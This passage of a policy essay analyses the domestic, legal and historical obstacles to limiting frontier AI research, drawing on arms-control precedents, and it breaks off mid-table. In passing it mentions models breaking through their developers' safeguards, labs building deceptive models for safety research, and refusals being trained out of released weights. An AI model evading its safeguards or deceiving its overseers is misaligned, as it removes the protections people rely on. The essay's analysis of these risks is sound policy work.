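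Neither side would learn about research on a few dozen chips from declarations of large training runs. Like a fixed cap, these declarations would also become less useful as methods improved. A warning would come too late if a state had already trained and copied its model. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue during training, with a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. A government could accept all this without slowing its own research, so it might agree to these warning measures long before it agreed to a limit.

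## Which domestic interests and laws work against a limit?

A government could refuse a limit because of the losses it would impose on domestic companies, even if it trusted its inspectors and expected its rival to comply. Suppose a limit would cost five companies $20 billion each, and would make 340 million people safer by an amount each of them values at $500. The total benefit would be $170 billion, against a cost of $100 billion. But each company would have a strong reason to lobby against the limit, while hardly anyone would lobby for a benefit worth $500 to them. The economist Mancur Olson used this imbalance to explain why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. This can happen without corruption, because ministers hear detailed objections from companies and very little from anyone else. The imbalance matters most when nobody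 is confident where the national interest lies.

### How much of America's growth comes from AI?

On 25 November 2026, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of annualised third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a post on a partisan blog, claims that AI powers 65 per cent of American growth. Its breakdown shows that business investment contributed a little over 2 points, about half of the total. Much of that was computer equipment. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* reports that, in the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent while housing investment fell.

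These figures exaggerate AI's contribution because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. About three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre goes on chips and other computer gear. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre and imports all the gear, investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $750 million, so GDP rises by only $250 million. Analysts at Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*. On that estimate, AI's net contribution would be little more than half a point even if AI accounted for all business investment. The true figure could be higher because some of the imported equipment may have gone into inventories, which the statistics count separately.

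Economists have the same dispute about 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports estimates that AI spending produced 92 per cent, 39 per cent or as little as none of that year's growth. Goldman Sachs economists put the contribution at "basically zero". Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts it at 0.4 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points, which would be around a fifth of growth. Trump and his advisers took the high figures as proof that regulation must not get in AI's way. If the low figures are right, a limit would do much less damage to current growth than they fear.

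A limit on frontier research would also leave some of this investment in place, because companies need data centres to run existing models. Some of the workers and money freed from AI projects would go elsewhere. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* says that builders in parts of the country can't find construction workers and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025.

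### Shares, debt and tax

A limit would probably affect share prices sooner than construction, because investors are paying for profits they expect from better models. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, and Nvidia has become the world's most valuable company by selling AI chips, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

Losses would spread beyond investors. The National Memo points out that total wages rose by only 0.6 per cent after inflation over the past year, far too little to explain consumer spending that grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the first estimate. Its explanation is that richer households are spending their gains from shares. If a limit wiped $5 trillion off American shares and households cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $150 billion, or about half a per cent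 of a $31 trillion economy. Technology companies have also borrowed heavily to pay for AI, according to Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*, so their lenders could lose money too.

The AI boom may end without a limit. HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* mentions an AI-led sell-off in shares, and Morningstar projects a slowdown in AI spending in 2027. A limit would do less economic damage if it took effect after a crash, but a president who signed one just before a crash would get the blame for all the losses.

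Tax revenue depends on AI mainly through company profits and investors' gains. HeadTopics reports that American corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter. If that is an annual rate, as is usual for this statistic, the 21 per cent federal tax on profits would raise at most $43 billion a year from the increase, only part of which is due to AI. Companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, so the building boom brings in less tax than its size suggests. States such as California, which rely heavily on taxing the capital gains of wealthy residents, are more exposed to a fall in share prices.

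### How two start-ups helped to change Europe's position

Companies smaller than Nvidia can also influence a government. In autumn 2023, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament were close to agreeing on duties for foundation model developers in the AI Act. At a technical meeting on 9 November, officials from several countries objected to any regulation of these models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy to pressure from national AI companies, above all Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France.

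Later that month, the three governments called in a joint paper for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models (Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023), with no sanctions at first (Euractiv, 2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology (Digital Watch, *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). That argument would rule out almost any limit on research. Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether the companies followed the codes, and reported that AI experts had sent the German government a letter of protest.

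The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final text, agreed that December, kept binding duties for all providers of general-purpose models and added stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can fine providers that break these duties. The text also kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply, and gave providers of open models lighter duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Most European models of the time fell below the threshold for the stricter duties.

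The timing suggests that lobbying mattered, but the governments may also have believed that Europe needed its own AI companies. That belief looked less secure within three months of the deal, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The episode is only indirect evidence about limits on research, since the three governments were resisting paperwork and safety tests. They would presumably have fought harder against a cap on training.

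### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. That was about 2.5 per cent of the $3.1 billion that all independent groups had spent on congressional elections by late October, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections*.

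It is unclear whether supporters of looser rules or supporters of stronger safeguards spent more. CNBC's figures, relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, are about $34 million for Leading the Future, which favors looser rules, and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards. Another count is $36 million for supporters of looser rules and $25.6 million for the other side.

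The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost.

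These results don't show that the money had no effect. Both networks spent most of it in primaries, where few people vote and candidates may be little known. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after one group spent $877,000 on advertising for his opponent, and he told the Los Angeles Times that he couldn't compete (*'I got crushed'*, 2026). Money can also influence legislators before anyone spends it, since a member of Congress may avoid a fight with a network that could finance the next challenger. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

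The advertisements rarely offered voters a choice between AI policies. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network backed both candidates. Neither network campaigned for a cap on research, so a candidate who wanted a pause had no equally rich sponsor.

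### Developers who ask to be slowed down

Some of the companies that would lose most from a limit have asked for one. Several of Amodei's rivals supported his call for pacing in September 2026, and more than a thousand employees of leading developers had asked for pacing that July.

AI companies that call for limits may be sincere. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, so one that fears the technology has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which is expensive for a company in a close race. Employees who own shares also stand to lose money from a slowdown.

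Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks established companies want strict rules that newcomers can't afford. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but all of a start-up's revenue if it earns $50 million. Other critics fear weak rules that look strict. According to Common Dreams, Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that under Amodei's plan companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was the industry's October draft, which would also have overridden some state AI laws.

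Sacks's theory fits the waiting period poorly, because the rule would burden the leading developers most and not affect start-ups. The theory fits licensing better, especially if every developer needs a licence. Bullock's evidence is more specific, but several companies wrote the draft together, so it may have been weaker than Anthropic wanted. On 30 November, Amodei promised that one of his top priorities would be legislation that is based on his five principles and leaves states largely free to go further. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills, and its lobbying in 2027 should show whether he was right.

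Conviction and profit can both motivate the same campaign. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because of their beliefs, and bootleggers supported them because they profited. The bans had the same effect regardless of motive. Legislators can likewise judge an AI bill by whom it exempts and who chooses the auditors, whatever its sponsors want.

A limit would still face plenty of opposition even if the leading developers sincerely supported it. Nvidia earns more when developers train bigger models, venture capitalists own shares in companies that hope to catch up, and builders want to keep building. An official who prefers to do nothing can also cite suspicion of regulatory capture as a reason, as Sacks did.

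### What American law would allow

Courts could overturn a limit even after Congress passes it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines free speech, agency authority and due process as possible legal obstacles to two policies: licensing, where a developer needs approval to train or release a model, and classifying AI research as secret, as the United States does with nuclear weapons research. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so they have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

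The argument that code is speech owes much to Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" his paper or source code (appeals court opinion, *176 F.3d 1132*). He sued, and in May 1999 a divided three-judge panel ruled that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to Internet Library, the rules failed because they lacked procedural safeguards. The panel also stressed that not all software is expression (Global Freedom of Expression, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, 1999).

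That September, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling in its order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they could do so, the government relaxed its rules on publicly available encryption code, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which only a machine can use.

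Classifying research would be the hardest limit to defend in court. American courts rarely let the government forbid a publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the standard from that case requires "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what was supposedly the design of a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so higher courts never reviewed the order. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities by then. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had done nothing comparable, which is still true, although several models have since broken through their developers' safeguards.

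MIRI's draft treaty, which would forbid people to publish or teach banned research, has the same problem. Ratifying it would not solve this, because the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override constitutional rights.

Licensing is easier to defend because courts accept it if officials apply clear standards, decide promptly, justify any refusal and allow an appeal to a judge. A rule that depends on what a model writes must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more than necessary, while one that ignores content needs only an important interest. Judges have upheld content-neutral rules for code that breaks copy protection or helps people make untraceable guns. A compute cap should have a good chance of being upheld, since it limits the number of operations regardless of what the model will write. However, Mark and Scher warn that an outright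 moratorium could count as censorship in advance if courts decide that the First Amendment protects AI development. The Sanders–Casar pause therefore looks legally riskier than Amodei's waiting period.

A US president couldn't safely impose limits on AI research without Congress. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and no agency has it for AI research. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to secure supplies for national defence. Nobody challenged the order in court before Trump revoked it, but Mark and Scher think another attempt would be too risky.

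After Congress passes a law, the ordinary procedure for writing a rule under it may be too slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. Together these can take 210 to 240 days, longer than the six months a fast developer might need to produce its next model. Congress could exempt AI rules from most of these steps.

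Due process would affect how a government imposes a limit but would not prevent one. A developer would usually get a hearing before losing a licence, though officials can act first in an emergency, as they do when they seize diseased food. Mark and Scher find no constitutional right to innovate, but they leave open whether the government would owe developers compensation for money already spent on a model. Courts seldom award compensation when a rule leaves a business with other ways to earn money, but the sums in AI are so large that even a small chance of having to pay could worry a finance ministry.

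### Freedom of research elsewhere

Several constitutions protect research more directly than the American one does. Germany's Basic Law declares science, research and teaching free and lists no exceptions, so the German government would have to justify a limit by pointing to something else the constitution protects, such as life and health. But in 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetic engineering, including for researchers, partly because science did not yet fully understand its long-term effects. A government could make a similar argument for limiting frontier AI.

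The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint, but lets legislators restrict it if the restriction is proportionate and leaves the core of the right intact. China's constitution also guarantees freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts can't strike down a statute for violating it, so the guarantee would hardly stop the government from imposing a limit.

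The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the freedom "indispensable for scientific research" and everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. China and every EU member have ratified it; the United States has signed but not ratified it. Opponents of a limit could cite both rights. But Article 4 allows limits that are set by law, are compatible with the nature of these rights and serve only the general welfare. The UN committee that interprets the covenant supports precaution when science might cause unacceptable harm, though it expects states to justify any restriction on the content of research.

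The table compares two kinds of limit. American agencies lack the necessary authority, but Congress can grant it. Of the other obstacles, only free speech protections seem likely to block one kind of limit outright.

| Legal barrier | Cap on training compute | Ban on publishing or teaching research |
|---|---|---|
| US free speech | Probably lawful if it ignores content | Probably unlawful without proof of immediate, irreparable damage |
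| US agency authority | Needs an act of Congress | Needs an act of Congress |
| US due process | Needs notice and usually a hearing | Needs a fair way to challenge a decision |
| German and EU freedom of research | Must be proportionate | Must be proportionate, which is harder to show |
| International covenant | Must serve the general welfare | Same, with a heavier burden of justification |

### What voters want

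Limits on AI are more popular than the record of American legislation suggests. In a CNBC survey, 52 per cent of registered voters thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules, and 32 per cent thought they should continue without a pause. This is UA.News's paraphrase of the question, and the exact wording could matter a good deal. The paraphrase describes a pause that ends when Congress acts, with no mention that China might continue development or that share prices might fall. Adding either would probably lower support.

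Most other polls ask about something broader. In a Pew survey cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), 58 per cent of adults worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that three in four Americans thought AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm, according to Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*. Someone who wants only better protection for children who use chatbots could give either answer.

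Voters had the most effect where they could decide directly. On 3 November they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent opposed building one in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Supporters of data centres can answer local complaints by appealing to national rivalry. Kevin O'Leary, a businessman who faces opposition to the huge data centre he plans in Utah, said on television that if people wanted China to lead, they should "just stop building data centers". His financial interest is a reason to look for better evidence for the claim, although it doesn't make the claim false.

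The effect on national policy is harder to judge. In exit polls, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But Trump's approval was at a record low, petrol cost more than $4 a gallon and the country was at war with Iran, so Democrats might well have won even if AI had not been an issue. Some of the new members of Congress want a pause, but Congress had not passed one a month after the election. Most worried voters have more immediate concerns than superintelligence, and legislators can respond to many of these concerns without limiting research, by opposing a local data centre or promising lower electricity bills.

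## When have states accepted limits on research?

Governments have accepted limits on nuclear, missile and biological work despite objections from their own soldiers, companies and scientists. Usually they gave up a weapon or a visible test but continued the underlying research. Limits on research itself have been rarer, and the ones that took effect were narrow.

| Case | What it forbade | Did it cover research? | How others checked | What states gave up | What happened |
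|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National work on atomic weapons | Yes | International ownership and inspection | Nothing, as it failed | An arms race |
| Nuclear test bans, 1963–96 | Nuclear explosions, at first only above ground | No | Seismometers, air samples, satellites | Proof that new designs work | Tests became rare, but the full ban isn't in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defence | Not in the laboratory | Satellites | A possible defence | The United States left in 2002 |
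| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | No | No routine inspections | Weapons many generals thought unreliable | The Soviet Union cheated |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Some gene-splicing experiments | Yes | Other scientists | Seven months of work | Safety rules replaced it |
| US gain-of-function limits, 2014 and 2025 | Federal money for some work on pathogens | Yes | Funding agencies | Some projects | The first pause ended in 2017 |

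### The Baruch Plan

The nearest precedent for MIRI's draft treaty is an American plan that never took effect. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. According to his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would manage all dangerous nuclear work and have the "sole and exclusive right" to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and their citizens could still do other nuclear research under licence. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless work was "not hard and fast" and wanted a way to adjust it, much as MIRI's agency could move the boundary between controlled and banned research.

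The monopoly would have made inspection easier. Any suspicious plant outside the authority would have been illegal, so inspectors wouldn't have had to guess what it was for. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), on which Baruch based his plan, proposed giving the authority only the dangerous activities and leaving "as much freedom as possible to national and private research".

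The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should make concessions first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little until later. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months, when only the United States had any, and left each country to punish its own violators.

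A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the Americans were sending their troops home and feared the Soviet army in Europe, so they refused to surrender their bombs without adequate controls. At the end of 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further.

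American officials also underestimated the Soviet Union. Vannevar Bush had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but in 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Leaders who expect to stay far ahead have little reason to give up their lead for an agreement.

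Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from one episode, and they list differences that make limits on AI harder to agree on in some ways and easier in others. Companies already earn money from AI in many industries, whereas nuclear energy had almost no civilian economy in 1946, so a limit on AI would cost more. But the great powers were further apart in ideology in 1946 than they are today, and they knew less about each other.

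### Test bans

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop some of their nuclear tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries can detect such explosions from outside the testing country's borders, so no state had to admit inspectors. Underground tests are harder to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators left them out of the treaty after a dispute over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Weapons designers moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than it had before.

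In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear test explosions, but it can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China haven't, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025.

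States found a ban on nuclear tests easier to accept because they could keep doing research. After its last test in 1992, the United States paid for supercomputers to simulate explosions and for plutonium experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. It could check its simulations against more than 1,000 past tests, while China had 45. India refused to sign the 1996 test ban treaty partly because the nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons in the laboratory, and it carried out its own tests two years later. A limit on frontier AI could provoke the same complaint from countries with less experience of large training runs.

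A large training run is the closest thing in AI to a nuclear test, since outsiders may be able to detect it and developers learn from it whether their ideas work at scale. But a nuclear test only confirms a design, while a training run produces the model, so a developer who gives it up loses much more. A fixed cap on training computation would also limit capabilities less each year, because developers can train increasingly capable models with the same 10²⁵ operations. The 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests agreed in 1974 did not have this problem, since an explosion of that size does the same damage now as it did then.

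### Where does research end?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 came closer to limiting research. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if one built a shield against missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through it. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, the treaty let each country defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. A protocol later cut this to one site. Neither country could "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

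The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't ban research, and it didn't define where research stopped and development began. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that year that the ban applied once a prototype left the laboratory for field testing, which was roughly when the other side could see it. The parties used their own satellites and similar means to check compliance, and discussed problems in a standing commission, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

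In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. Two years later his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, claimed that the treaty allowed states to develop and test systems that used new physical principles, wherever they were based. Smith and most of the other American negotiators disagreed. Reagan's officials said their broad reading was legally correct but that they would keep to the narrow one for the time being.

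Even the narrow reading of the treaty allowed a lot of research and testing. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported Reagan's programme and urged him to adopt the broad reading, lists conceptual designs, laboratory tests and field tests of some fixed, land-based components among the work he was already pursuing. Officials also planned tests of devices they called "subcomponents" or "adjuncts", because the treaty restricted only systems and their components. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* mentions an even looser view, in which development could continue until just before deployment.

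Smith's line would be hard to draw for foundation models because their development has no equivalent of the move from the laboratory to the test range. A developer designs, trains and tests a model in the same data centres, and can deploy it there without outsiders noticing. A compute threshold would give inspectors something to measure, but lawyers would soon argue about whether two linked training runs count as one, or whether training after the main run counts.

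The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty more visibly. American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Soviet leaders admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty. The treaty still lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. It doesn't forbid research, and it lets states hold dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that suit those purposes. Testing an anthrax vaccine, for example, requires live anthrax. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, after officials concluded that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

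The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

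Other countries then spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheating but would expose biodefence work and company secrets, an example of the transparency trade-off. The same year, newspapers revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials described the work as defensive research, which may have been true, but a foreign government would have had trouble telling whether it was.

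An exemption for AI safety research could cause similar arguments. A laboratory may have to build a deceptive model to find out whether a training method makes models deceptive. The exemption in Amodei's waiting period is supposed to be narrow, but regulators would have to decide case by case whether an experiment served safety, capability or both.

### Risky experiments

Biologists have sometimes stopped research before anyone built a weapon. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. They worried about bacteria carrying toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories with precautions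 that matched the danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

The pause lasted seven months, and the scientists who called for it could stop their own experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, and hardly anyone was making money from it: Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, opened in 1976. AI developers would face a much longer wait, and they have customers and shareholders to satisfy and data centres to pay for. The moratorium also did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme, which was beginning to use genetic engineering at the time.

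The US government imposed its later limits through public funding. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and some of it makes viruses more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread between mammals through the air. It asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. Officials soon exempted several projects, and in December 2017 they replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals.

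In May 2025 Trump went further and ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. He also suspended it in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy, and asked for a plan to govern research that the government doesn't fund. Although he has refused to slow AI, he was willing to halt a whole class of experiments in case one went wrong.

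Trump has several reasons to treat the two differently. He believes Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, so the danger seems real to him. The research has few commercial backers, and nobody promised it would add several points to economic growth. An agency can also stop a grant without a new law, whereas frontier developers pay for most of their own work. The order shows his administration will accept a limit on research if it believes the harm is real and expects to lose little.

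### The peaceful-use bargain

Governments that give up a weapon usually want to keep the useful technology behind it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and other members promise to share equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate on disarmament, though many of the other members think they have failed to do so.

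Inspectors can check compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because civilian and military material usually differ. Most reactor fuel is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope, while a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. But the same centrifuges make both, and by the time uranium reaches 20 per cent, about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for bomb material is done. Iran has defended its enrichment as its right under Article IV of the treaty.

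Foundation models have no property like uranium's enrichment level that separates safe uses from dangerous ones. The same weights may help one person plan a safe chemistry experiment and another plan a dangerous one, so a government can't export the first ability without also exporting the second. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can often train the refusals away. American planners made a comparable mistake in 1946 when they hoped to supply other countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel isn't technically possible, and Baruch warned that the public overrated the idea.

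A closer copy of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain would let the leading states keep the model weights and give other countries access over the internet, with monitoring for misuse. Hospitals abroad could then use a strong model, but their governments couldn't modify it. The recipients would also depend on a supplier that could cut them off, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. The agreement couldn't include an equivalent of the treaty's Article IV, which gives countries a right to build their own reactors, because a right to build frontier models would defeat the purpose of the limit.

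### Scharre and Lamberth's conditions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They conclude that states want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. The limit is then more likely to work if the rule is clear, states are able to obey it, others can check that they do, and few countries have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth are writing about military uses of AI, so some of these conditions don't fit research limits well.

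Whether states accept limits on a technology depends most on its military value. States have given up chemical weapons much more readily than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. This makes states less likely to accept limits on foundation models, which defence ministries expect to help with tasks ranging from repairs to cyberattacks. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from extra warheads once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

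A weapon's horribleness could outweigh that value, but people often recognise it late. States understood the full horror of poison gas and nuclear weapons only after armies had used them. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction has a stronger reason to limit it than there was for any weapon in the survey. Governments that don't expect extinction are weighing a visible benefit against an accident that hasn't happened.

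A rule against "AI" would be much less clear than a rule against gas. CNAS compares it to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization." A training cap is clearer, but it depends on a technical detail, and Scharre and Lamberth found that early bans on new weapons do better when they target a weapon's purpose. The ban on blinding lasers, for instance, covers weapons designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power. Targeting purpose wouldn't help with loss of control, because no developer intends to lose control of a model. Regulators would probably have to use technical thresholds and keep revising them.

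States can also break a rule by accident. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London, after which Britain bombed Berlin and both sides abandoned restraint in bombing cities. Developers could accidentally exceed a limit on a model's capabilities, but they could hardly exceed a compute cap by accident.

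Some treaties have succeeded without inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provisions, perhaps because governments assumed they could watch each other's shipyards. Governments can watch large data centres in a somewhat similar way, but not small experiments.

On the number of states, foundation models look better, since the United States and China have most of the frontier compute. That may not last. Lamberth and Scharre cite evidence that the compute needed to reach a given score on an image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If frontier models followed the same trend, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take

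10²⁵ ÷ 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

after three years. That is less than MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴, and many more countries could afford it.

A compute cap therefore meets several of the conditions, at least for a few years, while a ban on research ideas meets hardly any. The same article notes that none of the European arms treaties signed between 1868 and 1936 tried to stop the underlying science, such as chemistry or the combustion engine. Scharre and Lamberth's scale also leaves out what civilians would lose, because most of the weapons they studied had little civilian value. Including that loss would make a limit on foundation models look less attractive than their conditions suggest. Including the danger a model poses to the country that builds it, which few weapons pose to their owners, would make a limit look more attractive.

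### How do treaties end?

Before agreeing to give up years of AI progress, a government would want to know how it could leave the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of well-known arms and environmental treaties. The table shows six of these treaties.

| Treaty | How long it was meant to last | How a member can leave | Who has left or tried |
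|---|---|---|---|
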